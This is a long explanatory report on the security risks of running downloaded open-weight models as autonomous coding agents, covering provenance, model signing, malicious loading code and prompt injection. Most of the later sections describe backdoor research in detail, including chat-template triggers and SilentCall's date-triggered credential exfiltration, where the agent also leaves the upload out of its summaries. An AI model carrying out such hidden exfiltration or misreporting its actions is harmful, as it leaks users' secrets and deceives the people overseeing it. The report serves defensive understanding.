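# Running open-weight models of uncertain origin as autonomous agents

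## What is downloaded, who made it, and what an agent can do with it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight if people can freely download, use and modify its weights. Developers usually don't release the training data. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on economic and security relations with China, reserves the term "fully open-source" for models that also come with their code and training data, and adds that most models called open are only open-weight.

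An AI agent can act by itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in information, keeps track of its state over many steps, makes plans and uses tools to change its surroundings. Chu argues that every design choice that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit.

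Suppose a ten-person software firm wants a coding agent. An employee has found a Chinese model on Hugging Face, a model hub (a public site for sharing models). Somebody trained the model further on programming tasks, then compressed it to fit on a single workstation. Nobody at the firm recognizes the account that uploaded it. The agent would get a shell, which would let it run any command a developer could type, along with the firm's code repository and the credentials used to install new software on customers' servers.

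The firm's choice is reasonable. DeepSWE is a software-engineering test that runs every model in the same agent software. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's latest report, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average of $3.99 each, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. A compressed copy of GLM-5.3 on one workstation may well do worse, but it has no fee per task, and the firm's code stays on its premises unless the agent sends it out.

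### What comes in the package

Most of the download is weights. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 27 billion of them. A programmer can read source code line by line and find an instruction that deletes a file on a certain date, but weights contain no such line, because a model's behavior is spread over an enormous number of multiplications. The ordinary way to learn what a model does with an input is to run it on that input.

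There is a small, recent exception. In *64 posts tagged “qwen”*, Willison describes work by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, who found that frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and even modify a model's raw weights given as plain text. Willison then had Qwen 3.8 27B interpret weights on a laptop. But only a tiny network fits into a prompt. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model would take up well over a hundred gigabytes as text.

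The firm's file also differs from the base model that the Chinese developer released. Somebody made a fine-tune by training the base model further on new examples, which changed its weights. People often publish such changes as an adapter, a small file that the user adds to the base model. Somebody, perhaps the same person, then made a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes; at four bits they take up about 14, which fits on a good desktop graphics card. The rounding alters nearly every number, so comparing the copy with the original byte for byte is useless.

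Two other parts of the package are ordinary code. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads. It marks which words came from the user and which from a tool, and it can add words of its own. Some packages also include loading code, which runs on the user's machine when the model starts up, before it produces any text. The software that loads the model commonly requires the user's permission to run this code. A programmer can and should read both parts.

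### Who makes the copies that people run

Models like the firm's are common. In the newest count, from the end of November, Hugging Face had more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family among over 3 million public models (Reynolds, 2026, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, relayed by 凤凰网). Alibaba's own figure in August was more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), but Hugging Face counted 151,448 at the time (TNW, *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*).

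Hugging Face's figures are at least consistent with each other. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, found 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, and at that rate 151,448 would grow to a little over 170,000 by the end of November. Some of the disagreement is probably about what to count. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen.

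Most derivatives are small modifications by outsiders. In mid-2026 *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the hub, listed 134,553 for Qwen, of which 94,320 were adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 quantized (compressed) copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) counts 28,531 Qwen conversions in GGUF alone, a file format popular for running models on personal machines, so the two sources must use different counting rules. Qwen published only 54 of those conversions, so anyone who downloads a compressed Qwen model is almost certainly choosing among copies made by outsiders, some of them well known. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train versions, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August report, so many people are building on copies of copies. Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads had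 risen from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that such intermediaries now steer "a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

How much of all this is Chinese depends on the measure:

| Period | Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% (US: 15.8%) | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| The year to March 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Apparently 2025, top models only | over 45% | AI World |

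The difference between 17% and 41% probably reflects more than growth. About half of all downloads go to models from individuals or groups with no clear home country, so a country's share depends heavily on whether the total includes them. The direction is still clear. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have widened their lead since. But downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. AI World notes that the data include repeat downloads by the same person, and TNW notes that they leave out private deployments and other sites, such as Alibaba's own hub, ModelScope.

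A model with an American label may still be built on Chinese weights. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. The House has since opened an investigation into American companies' reliance on such models.

The same account reports that 85.6% of models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which should concern the firm more than any of the national figures. A fine-tune from an unknown uploader probably hasn't had many earlier users who would have noticed something odd. The uploader may also be an AI agent. 凤凰网 reported that software identifying itself as one created about one in seven of the hub's new repositories in September 2026.

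### From text to a running command

A model only outputs text. The agent harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into actions. OpenClaw is a harness that people run on their own machines and can direct from chat apps. Suppose one of the firm's developers asks the agent to fix the failing login test.

1. The harness collects the developer's message, its standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The chat template turns all of it into one text.
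2. The model continues that text. Part of the continuation is a tool call: a block in an agreed format that names a tool and what to do with it, in this case the shell and the command that runs the project's tests.
3. The harness recognizes the block and extracts the command. So far nothing has run.
4. The harness checks the command against its rules. In OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* the user's settings, a list of permitted commands and, where the settings require it, a person's approval must all agree. The "deny" mode blocks every command on the user's machine, and "allowlist" runs only the listed ones. In "ask" mode the user decides about unlisted commands, in "auto" mode an automatic reviewer looks at them first, and "full" runs everything without a prompt.
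5. If a prompt appears, the developer can allow the command once, refuse it, or allow it always, which normally puts it on the list. If a prompt cannot reach anyone, the default is to refuse. OpenClaw ties the approval to the exact command and folder and, where it can, to the script file involved, so that a swap between approval and execution stops the run.
6. The operating system runs the command, with whatever access to files and networks the harness has. The output goes back into the conversation as text, and the model continues from there, often with another tool call.

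A developer who approves a command may know very little about what it will do. Running the tests executes whatever code is in the test files, including code that the agent wrote a minute earlier. A standing permission for the Python interpreter allows every Python program to run. OpenClaw lets users narrow such permissions to particular arguments, but according to its documentation, approvals reduce the risk of accidents and do not make files read-only. Even careful review of each command can't prevent every harm because, as Chu points out, harm can come from a combination of actions that were each authorized. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a settings file and to post a bug report, and then include a password from the file in the report.

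### How users stop checking

A coding agent can produce hundreds of these prompts in a day, so people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and describes two ways to avoid it. One is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach, but someone has to configure it again for each new thing the agent needs. The other is to turn off all the prompts with a setting, which takes a second.

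The best numbers on how users respond to permission prompts concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of its prompts. That alone proves little, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. But 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts already off. Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, so they are able to refuse, but they rarely do so when asked to approve one shell command after another.

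Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval prompt, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the firm's developers would, and Anthropic published the result to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. Real developers may do better, but they would have to do much better for the prompt to be a serious barrier.

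OpenClaw has a different set of users, and some of them let the agent act without approval from the start. In May 2026 OpenClaw's documentation still listed its no-approval mode, which its developers call YOLO, as the default for commands on the user's own machine. By July the documentation no longer said this, but a single preset still switches the mode on.

### Who can shape what the agent does

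Five parties could influence the commands that the firm's agent ends up running.

- The original developer chose the training data and trained the base model. Whatever habits that training produced pass to the derivatives, unless later training happens to remove them.
- The fine-tuner changed the weights again, at a tiny fraction of the original cost.
- The repackager quantized the model, converted it to another format and chose which chat template and loading code to include. The firm's unknown account is at least this, and may be the fine-tuner too.
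- The hub controls the accounts and determines which file a user gets under a given name on a given day.
- The author of any text the agent reads can be anybody: someone who files a bug report, or who wrote a comment in a library that the firm uses. This person needs no access to the model at all.

Three different things can go wrong.

A planted backdoor is harmful behavior that someone deliberately trained into a model to appear only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a setting. SilentCall is an attack of this type. Planting a backdoor requires influencing the model's training or altering its weights, and anyone who then downloads the model file gets the backdoor with it.

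A model shows unintended conditional behavior when it behaves worse in certain contexts but nobody has shown that anyone planned this. For example, it may write weaker code when the request mentions a particular group. The effects can be indistinguishable from those of a backdoor, because the difference is whether someone intended the behavior, and the weights contain no record of intent.

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an outsider steers an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. This works even if everyone who contributed to the model was honest, and some models are easier to hijack than others.

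Suppose the firm finds its deployment credentials in a public bug report that the agent posted overnight. Any of the three could have produced that log entry. The developers would first want to know where the file came from and who had changed it.

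## What a record of origin can and cannot show

The developers would probably start with the model's page on the hub, which lists the uploader's account name, a description, and the files. They would want to know whether anyone tampered with the file after its publisher released it (integrity), who made the model (provenance), and whether it behaves well (trustworthiness). Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another.

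Even specialists conflate a model's origin with its trustworthiness. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented a standard for attaching digital signatures to models and wrote that it lets organizations verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of what they use. The standard does help with integrity and provenance, but it doesn't involve running the model or examining its behavior.

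A file can be intact and still come from an impostor. In early May 2026, somebody uploaded a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter to Hugging Face. It imitated openai/privacy-filter, a tool OpenAI had released in April to remove personal information from text. The security company HiddenLayer, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), found that the impostor had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a loading script that fetched and ran password-stealing software on Windows machines. The repository reached the top of the hub's trending list within 18 hours, with over 240,000 downloads and 667 likes, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. Most of the likes came from automated accounts, and many of the downloads may have too. An integrity check would have passed, because everyone who downloaded the repository got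 what the uploader had published.

A file can also be malicious even when it comes from the person it is supposed to come from. In early 2024, two releases of XZ Utils, a compression package that many Linux systems include, contained a backdoor. Larhzu (2024), the project's longtime maintainer, states that a fellow maintainer called Jia Tan created and signed both releases. Anyone who checked the signatures would have correctly concluded that Jia Tan had made the files.

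A model with no records may still be good. Most of the compressed copies on Hugging Face are presumably harmless, and the firm's may well be too.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, 256 bits for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same number, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the firm recorded the hash of the model it tested in June, it can confirm in December that it is still running the same file. A hash copied from the download page is much weaker evidence, because an attacker who can replace the file on that page can probably replace the hash too.

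A digital signature ties the hash to whoever holds a secret key. Since a model usually consists of several files, the standard from Maruseac and colleagues covers the whole package:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads).
2. It puts all the hashes into one list, the manifest.
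3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model files as they were.
4. The user's software hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. Any altered file fails.
5. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that the key belongs to whomever the user expected.

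Steps 1 to 4 concern integrity. Provenance depends on the last step, which requires the user to know whose signature to expect. Publishers who sign through Sigstore, a free signing service, tie the signature to an account they already have, and the user names that account when checking. But the standard also allows bare keys and certificates that publishers issue to themselves. If the firm's unknown uploader used one of those, a valid signature would show that this month's version came from the same stranger as last month's. That would make a hijacked account less likely, but the firm still wouldn't know who the stranger is.

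A signature also becomes invalid when anyone changes the model, even for good reasons. Even if Alibaba signed every base model it releases, the firm's four-bit copy would fail the check. The fine-tuner and then the repackager would each have to sign their new file and state which signed model it was made from. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, similarly recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later use, including when the model becomes an ingredient of another. They also report that users of model hubs at the time had no indication that an uploaded model matched what its training was meant to produce, and no way to trace it to its creator.

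Some publishers have started signing their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. HiddenLayer, which helped write the signing standard, lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs adopting it. Signing doesn't help much when a file comes from an account nobody recognizes.

### Bills of materials

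An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and software that make up an AI product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of entries. For each model, these include the name, version, producer, license, hash, training methods and lineage. The lineage covers any earlier model that was fine-tuned to make this one, or whose outputs were used to train it (distillation). The entries for each dataset cover its source, how its creators collected and processed it, and its hash. The bill also names its own author, who may not be the model's producer, and has a place for the author's signature.

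If the unknown uploader had supplied such a bill, the firm could compare the hash in it with the hash of its own file. It would have to take most of the rest on trust, because the weights contain no list of training examples. A signature on the bill would show who made these statements and that nobody edited them afterward, but the statements could still be false, or incomplete in good faith. Under the guidance, a bill's author who has no version number for a model, or no access to the file, should enter "unknown". An honest bill for a copy of a copy would probably have several such entries.

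The strongest reason to keep bills of materials is that they make it easier to respond to problems. When somebody discovers that a base model misbehaves, a company with good records can find out within minutes which of its products contain it. The G7 group writes that a bill is not sufficient alone, and that organizations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The group also considered a separate entry for how autonomously a system acts, which would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do, but decided against it. So a complete bill might not state whether the agent can run commands without asking anyone.

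The G7 guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the parallel duties in the EU's AI Act, however, will be binding once they take effect. Proposals in the United States would also require bills of materials by law.

### Names that change hands

In practice, people mostly judge a model's origin by its name. Mithril Security, a French company, showed the problem with this in 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company edited an open model from the research group EleutherAI so that it gave a false answer about who first walked on the Moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. It then uploaded the model under the account name "EleuterAI", which users could tell from the real name only by the missing "h".

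Even a correctly spelled name may lead to a different owner's file. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name and a model name, and when people delete their accounts, anyone can register the old account names. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. In the first, an account is deleted and downloads fail until somebody re-registers the name and uploads a new file under the old address. Users might notice the interruption. In the second, a company moves its models to a new account, and Hugging Face forwards requests from the old address to the new one, so existing code keeps working and nobody updates it. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the forwarding stops and the old address leads to the stranger's file without any interruption.

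Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names for each platform and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that ran them. On Google's platform, this was an isolated container with limited access. Since they reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models without an owner and blocked their deployment. The researchers also found names that could be registered again in the code of thousands of open-source projects.

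A recorded hash would stop this attack, since the stranger's file can't match it. The firm should record the hash of its first download and have its software reject any file with the same name but a different hash.

### Files that run code while loading

The researchers' code ran as soon as the platforms loaded the model. One common way to do this is with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, which for years was the usual format for model weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one kind can call any Python function. Whoever writes the file can therefore run commands with the permissions of the person who loads it. On the firm's workstation, those commands could read the deployment credentials. No agent harness is involved at that point, so the approval prompts would not appear.

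The safetensors format removes this danger by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file contains a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The website Hive Security says the format is designed so that it cannot execute code, and advises extra scrutiny of any model that comes without a safetensors version. PyTorch, the most popular software for training models, also has a restricted mode for reading pickle files, but Hive Security ranks this mode below safetensors.

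Neither measure changes how the model behaves. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors leaves its weights unchanged, so any backdoor planted in them remains. The format also offers no protection against other files in the same repository. The fake Privacy Filter came with instructions to run a separate script, which would have infected users' computers whatever format the weights were in.

### A backdoor outside the weights

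The chat template is a subtler problem than a malicious script because it can change the behavior of a model whose weights are clean. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (first posted February 2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues took ordinary models in GGUF format, which stores the weights and the template in one file, and added fewer than ten lines to the template, changing nothing else. When the user's request contained a certain ordinary phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction ahead of everything else the model read, in the position normally reserved for the operator's rules. Without the phrase, the template produced the same text as the original.

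They tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model ran under four conditions: the original or altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. This comparison showed that the phrase itself had almost no effect on the answers. In one experiment the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and in another it was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The researchers then gave three of the models tools and ran them on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel. In AgentDojo, a program checks whether the attacker's goal was reached.

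| Result with the altered template | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers (mean of 18 models) | about 90% | 15% |
| Answers with the attacker's visible link (mean) | 0% | about 90% |
| Attacker's goal reached, GPT-OSS-20B | under 1% | 69% |
| Attacker's goal reached, Mistral-8B | under 1% | 61% |
| Attacker's goal reached, Qwen3-8B | under 1% | 19% |

Qwen3-8B's lower figure is less reassuring than it looks. In most failed attacks, the model either focused on the user's task or reached its length limit while still reasoning. When an attack succeeded, the model's reasoning explicitly gave the hidden instruction priority.

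AgentDojo's defense against hijacking made no measurable difference, because it marks outside material such as emails and web pages as untrusted, and the hidden instruction did not arrive in such material. Only one of the three defenses included with a second set of agent tasks had much effect. It cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

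Two demonstrations used popular agent software without modification. In one, a shopping agent sent test credit card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached a checkout page, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three runs that did not reach checkout. In the other, a coding agent built a web application. When the developer used a common phrase about preparing it for release, the agent added a reference to a script on the researchers' server and did not mention this in its summary of the changes. The researchers ran this demonstration five times with the phrase and five times without it. The number of runs is small, but the results are consistent with the larger benchmarks.

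Nearly all of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse an openly harmful instruction more often. Within the study, though, models that followed instructions better were also more vulnerable. With the trigger, the smallest Llama model answered 19% of the factual questions correctly, and the largest answered 0.2%. Fogel and colleagues do not claim that better instruction-following caused the vulnerability. A causal link would be plausible, because a model cannot distinguish the operator's own rules from rules that somebody else put in the operator's position.

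The researchers also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and then removed them. The hub's scanners check for known malware, unsafe pickle files and similar technical dangers, and the example the researchers documented passed without a warning. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers wrote up their results.

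Even a perfect test for backdoors in the weights would miss this attack, because the attack is in the template. A signature over the whole file covers the template, but Fogel and colleagues note that people share GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were built. A signature also doesn't help if the attacker packaged and signed the file.

The template is short and readable, and the firm can compare it line by line with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. They consider the comparison impractical for a whole hub, because many organizations change templates for legitimate reasons, which would set off false alarms. They also suggest scanning for suspicious patterns, which would have caught their own examples, but a careful attacker could evade the scan. By their figures, though, Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files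 in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, which seems few enough for a determined team to review. A single firm with a single model can more easily discard the bundled template and run the model with the official one.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Comparing templates works because there is a readable original. Many of the proposals above borrow from software engineers' decades of experience with untrustworthy suppliers, but much of that experience depends on having something to read.

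A program can be malicious even when its source code is clean. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the classic example, which uses a compiler, the program that translates readable source code into a program a computer can run. Thompson first altered a compiler to add a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration, which recognized when the compiler was translating its own source code and inserted both alterations into the result. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both alterations from the source. Anyone who then used the existing compiler to build a new one from the clean source would get a compiler that still added the password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and that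 trusting the people who wrote it may matter more.

Fine-tuned models have a similar problem. Even if the person who made the firm's fine-tune published every training example and script, and the developers read all of it and found nothing wrong, the model could still have harmful behavior that came from the base model. Unlike Thompson's compiler, which restored the flaw every time, further training may weaken or remove that behavior, but the firm can't count on it.

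The XZ attack shows how few people may be checking something that many depend on. Jia Tan spent years gaining the maintainer's trust. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* says that several email accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to hand over more control, and that Jia Tan was speaking for the project by late 2022. The target was SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. SSH doesn't use XZ directly, but several Linux distributions had modified SSH to use another package, which brought in XZ's code.

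The discovery was partly luck. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of processing time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, traced the delay to XZ and found that part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases. The rest was in the public source code, disguised as test files. Most distributions that had adopted the backdoored versions had done so only in test releases.

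Trust is concentrated in the same way on the hubs. Many thousands of models descend from a few base models, often through a few popular repackagers, and hardly anyone examines what they download. But Freund's next step was to compare the release with its source and read the difference, which isn't possible with weights because they have no source in this sense. The nearest equivalent is the training data and training code, and even someone who read all of it could not work out exactly what the model would do.

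A suspicious user of ordinary software can also compile the published source and compare the result with the official program. The same check on a large model would mean training it again, which would cost millions of dollars and require the same data in the same order. Even then, tiny differences in how the hardware rounds its calculations would usually produce different weights, so outsiders can't confirm that a given dataset produced a given model. Meiklejohn et al. (2025), in *Position*, propose that publishers use Sigstore to prove certain facts about their training data. This would make the record much better, but a developer could prove which dataset went into a model without anyone knowing that the dataset contained poisoned examples.

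Backdoors in model weights are also harder to remove. Larhzu could identify the eight changes that had introduced the malicious files, and published clean releases two months after the discovery. A backdoor in a model's weights, such as SilentCall, can't be removed this way because it isn't a separate piece. The developer has to train the model further and then test whether the behavior is gone, and a test that uses the wrong trigger will find nothing even if the backdoor is still there.

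### How a model's origin drops out of the record

A record of origin can disappear without anyone acting maliciously. When Cursor, a coding tool made by the American company Anysphere, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026, the announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer known as Fynn noticed an internal name referring to Kimi in Cursor's server responses and posted about it. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said future announcements would be clearer about where models come from. Moonshot said Cursor was using its model with permission, through a commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

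eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That is a reason to expect Composer 2 to perform differently from Kimi on coding tasks. But it is weak evidence of what Composer 2 inherited, because computing power doesn't measure influence on behavior, and Composer 2 could have kept behaviors from Kimi that Cursor's training didn't address.

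Composer 2's lineage may also extend back beyond Moonshot. The House investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models names Composer 2, and the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) describes Moonshot as publicly implicated in large-scale distillation of American models. If that is right, Composer 2's full lineage would run from American models through a Chinese one and back to an American company. The lineage entry in the G7 guidance has room for this history, but someone who knows it has to fill it in.

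*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, is also based on Kimi K2.5. By then people knew to check where the model came from. They had learned that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5 from a leftover name on a server, and if Cursor had changed that name too, its customers might still think the model was entirely Cursor's own.

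## Backdoors planted in the weights

Even a complete record of who made the firm's model would not show what its weights do. A planted backdoor makes a harmful act likely when the trigger is present and leaves it close to absent otherwise, while the agent's ordinary work stays as good as before. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measure the harmful act with two conditional probabilities:

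- attack success rate = P(harmful act | trigger present)
- false triggering rate = P(harmful act | trigger absent)

A well-made backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and a false triggering rate near 0%. Researchers check whether the backdoor affects ordinary performance by comparing the backdoored model with a clean one on tasks that don't contain the trigger.

Ordinary training on two kinds of examples can produce this combination. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, write the attacker's goal as finding the weights that minimize

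(1 − α) × (average error on clean examples) + α × (average error on poisoned examples).

A poisoned example contains the trigger and the response the attacker wants, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the poisoned examples count. The clean examples keep the model useful and teach it to behave normally when the trigger is missing.

Benchmarks miss backdoors because a benchmark score is an average. A backdoor can change the score by at most the share of test questions that contain its trigger. An attacker who picks an unusual trigger can expect that share to be zero, and even one accidental trigger in a thousand questions would change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice. An agent's score might not change even when the trigger appears, because most benchmarks check whether the agent finished the task, and an agent can finish the task and do something else as well.

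A backdoor's trigger can be a writing style instead of a strange phrase that somebody might spot. Wei and colleagues used sentences reworded to sound like the Bible or a legal text, among other styles. In one test, models they had fine-tuned to react to the biblical style added the attacker's link to at least 97% of their answers to such text and to at most 2.5% of other answers. The attacker had not known in advance what task the models would be doing. If an assistant reads incoming email, anyone could send it a sentence in the trigger style.

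### From stop signs to agents

Backdoors in neural networks predate chatbots. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained an image classifier to read American road signs, but to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than one percent. They then retrained a backdoored network to read Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded it might, and its accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was present.

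In 2024 Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* studied language models that produced harmful text, such as code with security holes, only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a certain year. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, such behavior can survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior to train it away. Adversarial training may even have made the models better at recognizing their triggers.

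In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in agents that could use tools to run commands, click through websites or shop online, rather than in models that only wrote text. In some tests the trigger was in the user's request. In others it was in something the agent came across while working, such as a product listing, so the attacker didn't have to contact the agent's owner. With 500 or fewer poisoned training examples, three small open models carried out the attacker's action at least 85% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent.

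### How little poisoned data it takes

In these attacks, somebody deliberately trains the model to be malicious. An honest developer could also end up with a backdoored model, because developers train on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained some normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough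 for any model. With 250, the models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

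So strangers who write web pages should probably be counted among the people who could shape the firm's agent. But the experiment is far from a usable attack on an agent. Writing gibberish is about the simplest behavior to teach, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviors or for larger models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. An attacker would also have to get the documents into a developer's dataset, which Anthropic thinks was always the harder part.

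A malicious fine-tuner has none of these problems. That person chooses all the examples, trains last and can test the result before uploading it.

### SilentCall

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) at the company Armada took the role of such a fine-tuner. They built an agent that works properly until the date in its instructions reaches 2026. From then on, when it runs a command for the user, it also runs one that uploads the machine's credentials to the attacker.

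The researchers used two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had commercial models write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands. They then made two copies of each conversation, one dated before 2026 and otherwise unchanged, and one dated in 2026 with one added command, the upload. They trained on 3,181 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. The main training took about half an hour on four data-center GPUs. For comparison, they also trained a clean version of each model on only the copies without the upload.

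| On 1,000 test requests with each date | Clean twins | Poisoned models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious call, date in 2026 | 0% | 99.6% to 99.9% |
| Malicious call, earlier date | 0% | 0% to 0.6% |
| Correct command, earlier date | 87.5% to 87.7% | 88.0% to 89.7% |

The poisoned models were, if anything, slightly better at the user's task. Simple fine-tuning was enough to plant the backdoor. Some of the models also went through a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the attack, but this made almost no difference.

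No reply mentioned the upload when the models always chose the most probable next word, and fewer than 0.4% mentioned it when they chose more randomly. The researchers trained this omission unintentionally, by copying the replies in the poisoned conversations from the clean ones, which contained no upload to mention. When shown the same command and its result, the original Qwen models mentioned the upload in more than 90% of replies.

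In 95% to 97% of cases, the malicious call also came with the command the user needed, so a developer at the firm who reads the agent's summaries would see a correct account of a finished task. If approval prompts were on, the developer could see the extra command, but Anthropic's figures showed that Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt.

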